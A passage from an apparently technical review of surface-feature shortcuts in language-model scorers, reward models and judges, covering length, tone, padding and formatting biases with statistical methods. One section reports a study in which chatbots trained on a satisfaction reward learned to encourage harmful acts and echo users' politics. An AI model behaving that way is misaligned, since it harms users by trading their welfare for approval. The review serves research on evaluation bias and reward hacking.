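If a surface measure still has a nonzero coefficient after controlling for human ratings, that isn't proof of a shortcut, because the ratings are noisy. Suppose a perfect scorer responds only to true substance, and moral-word rate correlates 0.50 with true substance. If 40% of the variance in the human ratings is noise, the regression still gives moral-word rate a coefficient of 0.24, because moral-word rate helps predict the part of substance that the ratings miss. The same thing happens if the ratings leave out something relevant. For example, if raters were told to consider only honesty, length might have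 a coefficient because it correlates with thoroughness.

The coefficient can also be too low. If moral vocabulary impresses the raters too, controlling for their ratings hides part of the model's shortcut. So if a surface feature still predicts the model's score after controlling for human ratings, that is a good reason to edit the feature and score the text again. A coefficient near zero is reassuring only to the extent that the raters were careful not to be swayed by the feature.

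### Where a word list predicts little

Boustanifar and Mansouri's study is the clearest case of model scores that a dictionary fails to predict. They collected 1,946 earnings calls that large American companies held in 2024 and kept the part where managers answer analysts' questions. Seven models from different developers, all given identical instructions, rated each transcript on qualities such as sentiment, innovation and integrity. For comparison, the researchers computed a dictionary measure of each quality.

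The average sentiment score of the seven models had a correlation of only 0.29 with dictionary tone, and individual models ranged from 0.25 to 0.30. Dictionary tone therefore accounts for roughly 8% (0.29 squared) of the variation in how the models rank the calls. Yet the models correlated with one another at 0.85 on average.

The balance of positive and negative words explains little of the agreement between the models. Statistically removing dictionary tone from their scores lowers that agreement only from 0.85 to about 0.84. The obvious explanation is that the models take in the meaning of whole sentences. An executive who says that losses have narrowed is giving good news in negative words, and a language model can recognise this. But the models might also share a shortcut that the dictionary doesn't measure, such as a tendency to score confident answers higher, which would produce the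 same two figures. Boustanifar and Mansouri treat neither the dictionary nor the models as the truth, and they have no human ratings that could settle the question.

The pattern seems to hold for newer models too. When the researchers rescored 250 of the calls with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google, the two models' scores correlated at 0.92 with each other and at 0.33 and 0.32 with the dictionary scores.

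Other qualities gave different results. Model scores for innovation correlated 0.55 with the matching word list, so the list explained about 30% of the variance in the scores. A company that talks about innovation a lot would presumably tend to score well on it even if the model weren't counting words. For integrity, the quality closest to a value score, the models barely agreed with one another (0.32). Averaging all seven models' scores gave a usable ranking of calls (reliability 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the level of the scores was much less reliable (0.51). A fixed threshold, such as the 3 used in the German corpus project, depends on that level. A developer who switched to a different set of models could therefore keep quite different documents at the same threshold, even if surface features had no effect on the scores.

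### Positive words in reward models

A reward model is trained on human preferences to give a chatbot's answer a single score, which developers then use to train the chatbot. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, roughly 128,000 to 256,000 tokens per model. They then compared the scores with two sentiment dictionaries, AFINN-111, which rates words from −5 to 5, and Bing, which labels them positive or negative.

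When the researchers asked for the greatest thing ever, words with positive sentiment scored higher. One model's top-scoring words included "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder". Negative words scored higher when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The high-scoring words suited the question in both cases, so the first result is poor evidence that the models reward positive words in general.

Word frequency is a more convincing example of a shortcut, because how common a word is has little to do with whether it names the best or the worst thing. Even after Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, more frequent words scored significantly higher in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the "worst" thing, in five when it asked for the "greatest", and in only two when it asked for the "best". They suspect that the preference comes from the language models these were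 built on, which learned in pretraining to give common words higher probability.

They also found words for minority groups near the bottom of some rankings. One model ranked "homosexuals" below almost everything else in its vocabulary, among fragments of broken code. Sentiment and frequency measures aren't designed to detect this effect, and a regression wouldn't show it unless it included a list of such words.

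All of this concerns single words, which have no style separate from their meaning. In a thousand-word document, one word's effect could be far smaller or depend on the sentence around it.

### What surface features add to a measure of substance

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) ran a regression similar to the second one above, with a model's rating in place of the human one. They trained 11 chatbots by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward. The reward came from a small Llama model that predicted how satisfied a simulated user would be. In one setting, the user wanted encouragement to try something harmful, such as smoking to lose weight. In another, the chatbot was a life coach whose client had an ongoing problem. In a third, the user wanted the chatbot to repeat their own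 political opinions.

A second model rated how much each answer encouraged the harm or echoed the user's politics. The researchers regressed the reward on this rating alone, then added nine text features, including response length, the number of questions, cautionary phrases and the VADER sentiment of the opening sentences.

| Setting | $R^2$, rating alone | $R^2$, with text features |
|---|---|---|
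| Harmful advice | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Life coaching | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Political questions | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Simple features added about 0.19 in the two advice settings and 0.05 in the political one. Phrases of caution lowered the reward in all three settings, and in life coaching they mattered more than the harm rating. Questions to the user raised the reward in both advice settings.

Some of these simple features partly reflect the substance of a response. A response that says "consult a therapist" gives different advice from one that doesn't, and a refusal differs in content from an answer. The reward was also supposed to predict satisfaction, and people may like being asked questions. The increase in $R^2$ is therefore an upper estimate of how much the reward depended on surface features alone.

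The researchers calculated these figures on the same responses they used for fitting. With about 5,000 responses per setting and only nine features, ordinary overfitting should be tiny. A bigger problem is that they chose the features after reading responses whose reward differed most from the harm rating, so the features suit this collection and might do worse on another.

Eshuijs and colleagues point out that the 0.05 for life coaching may be low because the chatbots produced fewer harmful answers there, which would leave the regression with little variation in harm. The low figure therefore doesn't show that the reward hardly responded to harm. Value scores have the same limitation. If a corpus contains almost no cruel documents, cruelty will explain almost none of the score, however strongly the scorer would react to it.

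### Sentence length in stories and abstracts

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found one of the strongest links between model judges' scores and a simple text measure. A group of Llama and Qwen models rated 120 AI-written short stories from 1 to 5, reading each story alone, as a document scorer would. The stories formed 60 pairs, each with a shared premise. In each pair, one story came from a model trained to reason at length before answering and the other from a model without that training.

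The judge's link with average sentence length depended on what it was rating:

| Quality | Correlation with sentence length |
|---|---|
| Engagement | −0.70 |
| Emotion provoked | −0.43 |
| Authenticity | −0.32 |
| Empathy | −0.17 |
| Narrative complexity | −0.09 |

Sentence length alone accounts for about half of the variation in engagement scores but almost none in complexity scores. The link with engagement also holds between two stories on the same premise, so it doesn't come from differences in how well premises suit short sentences.

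This could be a shortcut, or short sentences could make a story more engaging. Seven human readers compared the same pairs, and overall they also tended to prefer stories with shorter sentences (correlation −0.59). That fits the second explanation, or a taste that people and models share. The readers are a weak control, though, because they agreed with one another barely more than chance, and the reliability of an average over five of them was about 0.27. In the earlier example of a perfect scorer, human ratings that noisy would raise the false coefficient for moral words from 0.24 to 0.39.

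Sentence length also can't explain the judge's most suspicious behaviour, its preference for the reasoning model's stories. The judge chose them in 59 of 60 pairs, while the readers gave them only 55% of their votes. In 20 of the pairs, both stories came from DeepSeek models whose sentences were almost equally long, and the judge still chose the reasoning model's story 19 times. Polish is one possible explanation, but the researchers didn't measure it because they knew of no standard formula for it.

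The direction reverses with journal abstracts. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, had three OpenAI models rate the research quality of journal articles from their titles and abstracts. For 500 articles in clinical medicine, words per sentence correlated at 0.31 with the average model score and at 0.15 with human scores. The gap was similar in four other health and life science fields, but in biology neither score correlated much with sentence length.

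The human scores in this comparison were Thelwall's own estimates, and one person's estimates are probably noisier than an average over several models. Noise weakens correlations, so it may explain part of the gap, rather than style. But noise alone would halve the correlation only if it made up about three-quarters of the variance in his scores. Kousha and Thelwall found the same pattern in almost 40,000 articles, using the average official score of each article's university department, though this is an even rougher measure of a single article's quality.

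### What a high or low $R^2$ would mean for a value score

Suppose a developer ran this test on a value-scored corpus and the surface measures reached a held-out $R^2$ of 0.70. A simple formula would then predict most of the variation in the scores, so the developer would have little evidence that the language model adds a judgement of values, although this would not prove that the scorer ignores substance. It would help to read next the documents whose surface features and substance suggest different scores, such as the ornate account of Dana's cover-up.

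A low $R^2$ is easier to over-interpret. It is evidence only about the features in the regression, and the DeepSeek stories and the low-ranked words for minorities show how much those features can miss. The regression also assumes that a feature affects scores in the same direction everywhere. The story judge gave higher scores to short sentences, while the research graders gave higher scores to long ones. In a web corpus that mixes fiction with academic prose, these effects could largely cancel out, so a scorer that relies on sentence length in both genres could still have a low $R^2$ overall. Separate regressions for each genre would reveal this.

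Even a small effect can change a corpus when the threshold is strict. If a feature correlates 0.20 with the score, its $R^2$ is only 0.04, but keeping the top-scoring tenth of documents still raises the feature's average by about a third of a standard deviation, again assuming bell curves.

Asking more models doesn't solve the problem, since they may all share the shortcut. In the story study, each of the five judge set-ups favoured the reasoning models in at least 87% of the comparisons that weren't ties, averaged over the five qualities. A researcher who looked only at the judges would have thought the result was clear and missed the mismatch with people who read the same stories.

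## Model graders compared with human graders on length

A researcher needs reliable human ratings of the same documents to detect a length shortcut with a regression, and the story study had only seven readers, who barely agreed. For essay grading, public collections contain thousands of student essays with human scores. Researchers have language models score these essays one at a time under a written rubric, much as a developer labels web pages. The rubrics cover writing quality, not values, so the results are evidence about a related kind of scorer.

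### The old complaint about counting words

Computers have graded essays since 1966. Perelman writes in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that advocates first defended the programs by pointing out how closely their scores matched human ones, but that this defence proved insufficient. One reason is that length alone predicts human scores well. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which most studies found correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 between length and score, and another study in which word count and its square explained 53% of the variance in human ratings. Some versions of e-rater, a widely used commercial grader, gave length even more weight than human graders did.

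Those older programs learned from human marks. A language model that has only a rubric to go on might treat length differently.

### How closely model scores follow length

Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, gave 18 open-weight models the official rubric for ASAP 2.0, a collection of argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. Each model scored the same 1,000 essays from 1 to 6. The median model scored the shortest fifth of the essays (up to 234 words) 0.52 points higher than the human graders did, and the longest fifth (478 words or more) 0.78 points lower.

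In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) used Llama-3.1-70B to score all of ASAP 2.0 and two collections of essays by learners of English, DREsS and ELLIPSE. The table gives the correlation between essay length and score in both studies.

| Essays | Model | Human scores | Model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, sample of 1,000 | Median of 18 models | 0.73 | 0.42 (range 0.24 to 0.51) |
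| ASAP 2.0, 24,728 essays | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS, 8,487 essays | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE, 6,482 essays | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.18 | 0.33 |

(The first row uses rank correlations and the others ordinary ones.)

Llama's measured sensitivity to length ranges only from 0.33 to 0.47, while that of human graders ranges from 0.18 to 0.71. So whether Llama appears more or less sensitive to length than people depends mostly on who graded the essays and for what purpose.

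Kucia and colleagues take the ASAP 2.0 result as a sign that the model sticks more strictly to the rubric, where people confuse length with quality. That may be right, but ordinary disagreement would also produce a lower correlation. A partial correlation helps here. It gives the link between model score $M$ and length $L$ among essays with the same human score $H$:

$$r_{ML \cdot H} = \frac{r_{ML} - r_{MH}\, r_{HL}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{MH}^2)(1 - r_{HL}^2)}}.$$

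When Rangel and Davalos used the same method to hold length constant instead, the median correlation between model and human scores fell from 0.53 to 0.36, so some of the agreement came from both scores rising with length. The correlation stayed positive for every model, so the model scores also reflect something about quality that word count doesn't measure.

Putting the three medians (0.42, 0.53 and 0.73) into the partial correlation formula gives a correlation of about 0.06 between model score and length when the human score is held constant. Among essays that people scored equally, the models barely favoured the longer ones. A scorer that copied the human marks with enough random error to correlate with them at only 0.53 would correlate with length at $0.53 \times 0.73 \approx 0.39$, close to the models' 0.42. This arithmetic is rough because the medians can come from different models,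 but it suggests that the models' lower correlation with length is weak evidence of any special resistance to it.

Random error can't explain the ELLIPSE result, because adding it to the human scores would give a correlation with length of 0.18 or less. Llama's scores correlated at 0.33, so Llama responded to length, or to something correlated with length, more than the graders did. Five of the six qualities scored in ELLIPSE concern language, such as grammar and vocabulary, and graders have little reason to reward a longer text for these. In a study of primary-school writing cited by Fleckenstein and colleagues, length correlated 0.62 with overall quality but only 0.09 with correct grammar and spelling.

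One possible cause of the link between Llama's scores and length is halo, a grader's tendency to let an overall impression affect every separate mark. The ELLIPSE prompt listed all six qualities together. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of 12 model graders, found that asking about each quality in a separate call roughly halved halo in the cheaper models. Nobody has tested whether this would also weaken the link with length in Llama's scores. If it did, developers who ask for several value scores in one prompt would have a reason to ask for each score separately.

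### A grader that only counts words

Essay researchers usually measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}.$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that people scored $i$ and the model scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance.

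On this measure, the best open-weight model that Rangel and Davalos tested reached 0.604. Word count alone reached 0.688 after they used 100 human-scored essays to set the cutoffs between scores. With the same calibration, the average of the best three models rose only to 0.621, still below word count. Stronger commercial models may do better. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748, but on just 50 essays, with a 95% interval of 0.588 to 0.853.

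In *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap for models small enough to run on a home computer. They tested four models with at most 3 billion parameters on 1,199 essays from an older ASAP collection. The best configuration scored 0.388, compared with 0.523 for length alone and 0.769 between two human graders.

The researchers' baseline needed no human scores. For each writing task, it gave the shortest essay the lowest mark, the longest essay the highest, and the rest marks in proportion. It had the advantage of drawing on the whole test batch, but so did the best model's scores, which fell only to 0.361 when the researchers fixed the scaling on 30 other essays per task.

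In 11 of 12 configurations, these small models also scored essays lower relative to human graders as the essays got longer. With one overall score per essay, Qwen2.5-1.5B overrated the shortest quarter of essays by 22% of the scale and underrated the longest quarter by 7%. Scoring separate qualities and rescaling the result reduced the gap between the two quarters from 29 percentage points to 5. A model's apparent length bias therefore depends partly on the prompt and the scaling.

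A word count does better at reproducing human marks because those marks follow length so closely, but this doesn't make it a good measure of essay quality.

### Longer manuscripts, higher scores

*MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in peer review, testing 21 models on 240 papers from 17 research fields. Model scores tended to rise with manuscript length, measured in either tokens or pages, and in several length ranges the rise didn't match the human reviewers' judgements. Gao and colleagues conclude that models overvalue long inputs regardless of quality.

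The evidence on papers is weaker than the evidence on essays. It consists of average scores at different lengths, with no coefficient and no control for the papers' quality. The closest thing to an experiment is a test that removed the reference list, which shortens a paper without changing its argument. Without the list, DeepSeek-V3's average error on a ten-point scale fell from 3.74 to 3.70 when it reasoned step by step, but rose from 3.26 to 3.37 when it scored directly. If length were inflating the scores much, removing the list should have reduced the error more consistently.

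General leniency can also be mistaken for a length effect. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared scores for submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, a GPT model 6.8, and Llama and Qwen models 7.9. A model that is equally lenient toward every paper will score papers of every length higher than human reviewers do, so only a gap that widens or narrows with length would indicate a length effect.

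Still, the essay results don't rule out a bias toward length among long documents. The ASAP 2.0 essays have a median of 345 words, while research papers run to many thousands. A web corpus contains documents of both lengths, and a scorer could score a 600-word post too low and a 10,000-word report too high.

### Regressing the gap on length

A more direct check subtracts the human score from the model score and regresses the difference on length:

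$$M_i - H_i = a + b\, z_i + e_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the length of text $i$ in standard deviations from the average. The intercept $a$ absorbs constant leniency, and the slope $b$ is zero if both scores rise equally with length.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example in which 120 learners of English write to a professor asking for more time. Three models and three people score each request for appropriateness from 0 to 5. For each standard deviation of length (9.5 words), the models' scores rise 0.23 points more than the human raters' scores (95% interval 0.15 to 0.32). A request that is 19 words longer therefore gains about 0.46 points more from the models than from the human raters.

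Kishore simulated all of these data and built in the length effect, so the results are not evidence of how real models behave. They do show that the check can find an effect that the usual statistics miss. In the same data, the averaged model score correlates 0.88 with the human average, and the two means differ by only 0.01 standard deviations.

The method also works well with noisy human scores. Noise can create false coefficients in a regression that controls for human scores, but here the random errors are unrelated to length, so they make the slope less precise without biasing it. Sorting essays by human score instead would introduce bias, because some essays reach the top group only because a grader was generous, and a fair model would appear to underrate them. Sunkavalli checked for this using essays with two human scores, one to sort by and one to compare against. The models still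 appeared to underrate good essays on two of the four essay sets, but the effect disappeared on the third and reversed on the fourth.

A model that uses a narrower range of scores than people do can still mislead the gap regression. The slope equals

$$b = r_{ML}\,\sigma_M - r_{HL}\,\sigma_H,$$

where $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_H$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. In the study by Rangel and Davalos, 97% of model scores were 2, 3 or 4, and the median model's scores had 0.62 times the spread of the human ones. With their rank correlations as approximations, the slope is $0.42 \times 0.62 - 0.73 \approx -0.47$ human standard deviations. But a model whose scores followed length exactly as closely as people's would still have a slope of $0.73 \times 0.62 - 0.73 \approx -0.28$. More than half of the apparent penalty for long essays could therefore come from the narrow range.

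Putting both sets of scores on a common scale before the regression removes that problem but brings back the other one, because random error lowers a correlation. Running the regression both ways would at least show how much the result depends on this choice.

### How far to trust the human scores

Every comparison so far treats the human score as the standard, but human graders may also use length as a shortcut. Fleckenstein and colleagues examined essays that secondary students in Germany and Switzerland wrote in 30 minutes for an English test. The students' English proficiency and background explained 38% of the variance in trained raters' scores, and adding essay length raised this to 62%. The raters may have overvalued length, or length may have reflected a real skill that the proficiency measures missed, such as writing fluently under time pressure.

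A second experiment shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. The researchers picked 45 of the essays so that short, medium and long ones had the same expert scores, then asked 84 trainee teachers to grade them with the same rubric. The trainees gave the longer essays lower marks, mainly among the weakest essays, where short ones averaged 2.33 and long ones 1.49. The trainees may have been penalising length, or the experts may have overrated the long essays, in which case the trainees were right to mark them down.

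Fleckenstein and colleagues side with the experts because they find it implausible that novices would be less biased than trained raters. That is a sensible default, but it relies on the raters' training rather than evidence from the essays. The models' harsh scoring of long ASAP 2.0 essays can be interpreted in the same two ways.

Longer answers can also have better content. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model judges marked answers to set questions, and the correlation between length and score within a question was typically 0.60 to 0.74. The answers came from two families of AI writers. One family wrote about 2.3 times as much as the other, but their average scores were almost identical (0.875 and 0.868). The judges probably gave longer answers to a given question higher scores because they tended to cover more of the rubric's points, not because they had more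 words. With only six sets of answers, though, the judges could have favoured length while the wordier family's content was weaker, so that the two effects cancelled out. Padding tests on model judges separate these effects by adding words without changing the content.

The defence of length is weaker for value scores. More space lets a student develop an argument, but length doesn't make a document more honest or kind. Human graders could still give longer documents higher value scores, and a developer who tuned a scorer to match them might never notice. When Rangel and Davalos added word count to the average of their three best models, again using 100 human-scored essays to set the scale, agreement with human graders rose from 0.621 to 0.758, about the same as agreement between two human graders (0.745). This was an improvement by the usual measure of accuracy, but they advise against it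 for consequential decisions because it partly copies the graders' own reliance on length.

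## Controlled tests of model judges for verbosity and tone

Unlike essay scores, controlled tests of model judges can separate the effect of extra words from the effect of the extra content that usually comes with them. A researcher takes an answer that a judge has already assessed, pads it with filler or rewrites it in an angry tone, and has the judge assess it again. Most of these tests use judges that compare two answers to one question, so the evidence is again about a related kind of scorer, not document value scorers themselves.

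### Counting changed verdicts

Judges sometimes contradict themselves when they see exactly the same prompt twice, so a raw count of changed verdicts overstates the effect of an edit. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, correct for this by sending every original prompt twice. Let $R$ be the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit, and $C$ the share that stay the same when nothing changes. The excess is

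$$E = (1 - R) - (1 - C) = C - R.$$

Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 11% of its verdicts when a note described one of the two assistants as a software engineer. But it also changed about 9% when the test was repeated unchanged, so the difference of about 2 percentage points could easily be chance.

The excess can underestimate the number of verdicts an edit changes, but not overestimate it. Suppose a judge changes 10 verdicts in 100 at random, and an edit changes 20. The random changes undo about 2 of those 20 and change about 8 of the other 80, so 26 verdicts change in total. Subtracting the 10 random changes leaves an excess of 16, although the edit changed 20.

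It also matters which answer is padded, because a test that pads only the better answer or only the worse one can miss a bias completely. A judge that favors padding makes a mistake only when the worse answer is padded, since the better one would have won anyway, while a judge that penalizes padding makes a mistake only when the better answer is padded.

### The first audits

Verbosity bias is a judge's preference for longer text when the extra length adds no content. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues described it in 2023, along with judges' tendencies to favour answers because of their position and to favour their own writing. Keita Saito and colleagues found that model judges preferred longer answers more than people did, also in 2023.

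CALM, a 2024 test suite by Jiayi Ye and colleagues, collected twelve such biases and found that even strong judges were susceptible to several of them. Its verbosity test padded only the worse answer, a natural choice when everyone expected judges to favor length. This design can't detect a judge that gives padded answers lower scores.

### Two audits that seem to disagree about length

In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judges from nine providers, some released as recently as March 2026, and found almost no verbosity bias. They measured the bias as the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict. They used 2,391 existing comparisons from MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with human preferences, and didn't artificially lengthen any answers. All 21 correlations were below 0.011.

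Soumik (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Judging the Judges*, using edited answers. A model expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts, so a fair judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one.

All five of Soumik's judges were also in the larger audit, so a different choice of models can't explain the disagreement:

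| Judge | Length correlation on MT-Bench | Preference for padded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

Both sets of results can be right because the tests measure different things. The padded pairs are meant to have equal content, so even a mild preference for length can decide which answer the judge picks. The answers in MT-Bench pairs differ in accuracy, relevance and much else, and those differences can outweigh length or cancel its effect. As with polish in a corpus, a near-zero correlation with length doesn't rule out that the judge relies on it.

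The correlations are surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction. Even an unbiased judge should show some correlation if the better MT-Bench answers tend to be longer. The judges' verdicts overlap a lot, so one unusual sample could have made all 21 values small. The way the audit paired lengths with verdicts may also have hidden part of the signal. Norman and colleagues recommend giving verbosity bias less priority in standard pairwise tests, but warn that their result covers only one rubric and one measure. The padded pairs are a good reason not to follow that recommendation yet.

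Soumik's bias scores are based on 50 pairs, so their standard error can be as high as 0.14. Claude's apparent preference for brevity may therefore be due to chance, while the scores of Llama and Gemini Pro almost certainly aren't. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the filler, so the two Gemini judges may have favoured its style rather than the added length, although Llama comes from another developer and favoured padding the most.

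A second set of 25 pairs tested whether judges prefer longer answers when the extra length adds content. Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges chose the complete version in 88 to 100% of cases. Claude and GPT-4o had no clear preference for filler, so this result shows that they respond to content. It is weaker evidence that the other three do, because a judge that only counted words would also choose the complete version.

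### Formatting and attempted fixes

Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of these judges. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose (+0.40 to +0.76). GPT-4o was nearly neutral (+0.10). Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time, compared with 73 to 97% for the four judges, so readability probably doesn't explain the whole preference.

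Soumik then compared nine ways to reduce bias. The most successful method on MT-Bench asks the judge to score the answers on five criteria and reason step by step, repeats the request with the answers in reverse order, and records a tie if the two verdicts differ. It raised agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini Flash, and both gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

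Better agreement didn't reliably mean less bias, though. No method reduced verbosity bias in all the judges. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini Pro. It also raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. Reversing the order of the answers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar from 73% to 62%, because recording a tie discarded correct verdicts.

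A developer who scores documents one at a time could use the reasoning step, though it would make the outputs much longer. Reversing the order requires at least two texts, so it does not apply here.

### Padding and tone in the judges of 2026

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues repeated nine of CALM's tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. They also added versions that put padding and fake citations on the better answer. For the padding and tone tests, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers to each maths or science question, one meant to be clearer than the other. It then padded the answers or rewrote them in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

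The table shows how the edit changed the share of verdicts that went to the edited answer, in percentage points.

| Judge | Padding on worse answer | Padding on better answer | Emotion in worse answer | Emotion in better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | +13 | +9 | +5 | −16 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | +2 | −4 | 0 | −61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 | −4 | −77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 | −1 | −55 |
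| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 | −1 | −60 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 | −2 | −70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 | −1 | −68 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, as the early studies would predict. The five newer judges penalized padding, and their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85% when the better answer was padded. CALM's original test, which padded only the worse answer, would have detected almost none of this bias, because the worse answer already lost 97% of the time and a penalty for padding could hardly make it lose more often.

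It isn't clear how much of this change comes from newer models and how much from different filler. CALM's prompt asks for redundant phrases, which read like padding, while Soumik's expansions elaborate in ways a reader might find helpful. GPT-4o is the only judge in both studies, and it was nearly neutral in both.

Marking down rambling answers may be good judgement when the task is to pick the better answer, but in a value scorer it would be a shortcut, because rambling doesn't make the act a document describes any less kind.

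Tone had by far the largest effect. When the better answer was emotional, the median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30%, so they usually chose an unclear answer over a clear but emotional one. Anger changed the most verdicts, leaving only 20% unchanged, compared with about 25% for sadness and fear and 56% for a cheerful tone.

The last result suggests that judges don't simply reward positive language. They chose the worse answer hardly more often when it was rewritten in a cheerful tone, and rewriting the better answer that way often made it lose. At least for answers to maths and science questions, these judges seem to favour a neutral tone over emotion of any kind.

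These figures probably overstate the effect of tone alone. One angry rewrite begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", which is also rude to the person asking. The rewrites can also make an explanation harder to follow, and clarity is the main difference between the two answers in each pair. Lukassen and colleagues didn't ask people to check whether the emotional versions were still clearer than their rivals. They found that differences between prompts account for 90% of the variation in which verdicts flipped, so some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none. Some of the rewrites that changed almost every verdict may have damaged the answer.

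Among the other cues, only fake citations changed more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for all five new judges. This happened whether the citations were added to the better answer or the worse one, and the judges marked that answer down in both cases. Some of the citations were absurd, such as a quotation attributed to Nelson Mandela about a bird leaving its nest, so marking them down was reasonable. The order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the new judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the two 2024 judges.

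Averaged over all twelve tests, the median 2026 judge had an excess of 9.7, compared with 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7 for GPT-4o. The 2026 judges have mostly lost the position bias of older judges, but tone and padding affect their judgments enough that they are no less biased than GPT-4o overall.

### Models built only for decisions

The October study focused mainly on a newer kind of judge, the typed decision model, which returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. Most of these models are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. They cost about a thirty-seventh as much as a 2026 language-model judge, so anyone with millions of documents to label may be tempted to use one.

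Tone biased all eight decision models in the study. When the better answer contained emotion, their median accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Padding the better answer lowered the median from 99% to 94%, a smaller effect than it had on the ordinary judges.

A fine-tuned model can also have a weakness that the original model barely has. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27. It is unclear from the study whether the fine-tuning, the form of the request or the missing explanation caused the difference. For document scoring, this means an audit of a large labelling model may not carry over to a smaller or specialised model derived from it.

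Counting only flipped verdicts misses some of the cues' effects. Under four of the cues, including tone, the median decision model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts. In document scoring, a shift of that size could move a page's score across a threshold.

### Changes inside a judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues studied what happens inside judges that rate one answer at a time. They took 4,500 answers to questions from nine benchmarks and edited each in seven ways, with a favourable and an unfavourable version of each edit. Seven judges rated the answers from 1 to 10. The unfavourable edits lowered every judge's average score, by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B. The favourable edits raised scores much less.

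For Llama-3.1-8B, the small open model that they studied most closely, length mattered more than tone:

| Edit | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| A few extra phrases | +0.16 |
| Shorter wording | −0.60 |
| Neutral, scholarly wording | +0.17 |
| Emotional wording | −0.07 |

The tiny effect of emotional wording is hard to reconcile with the pairwise results. One of the emotional answers describes "wretched, damp moss" in a "miserable forest", so the edits weren't obviously milder than those in the pairwise study. A forced choice between two correct answers can turn a small penalty into a lost comparison, which might explain part of the gap. The judges also differ, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest judge in the pairwise study, reacted least to tone there.

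Xu and colleagues ran the human check that the October study lacks. Six graduate students compared 500 original answers with versions edited for length or tone. Three students rated each pair on a five-point scale where 3 means equal quality. The average rating for overall quality was 2.94 for the length edits and 2.97 for the tone edits. If those averages combine lengthened and shortened answers, opposite opinions could have partly cancelled out, but students judged the length-edited answer worse in only 6.3% of individual ratings. The drop of 0.60 for shorter wording therefore looks like a real length bias in a judge that is given one text at a time.

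To find out how such edits affect a judge, the researchers recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it reads. The hidden states for unedited answers clustered tightly. Each type of edit shifted them away from this cluster along a few directions of its own, which became more distinct in later layers.

A direction like this could be a by-product of reading edited text, with no influence on the score. The researchers tested this by changing the hidden state $h$ at one layer directly,

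$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

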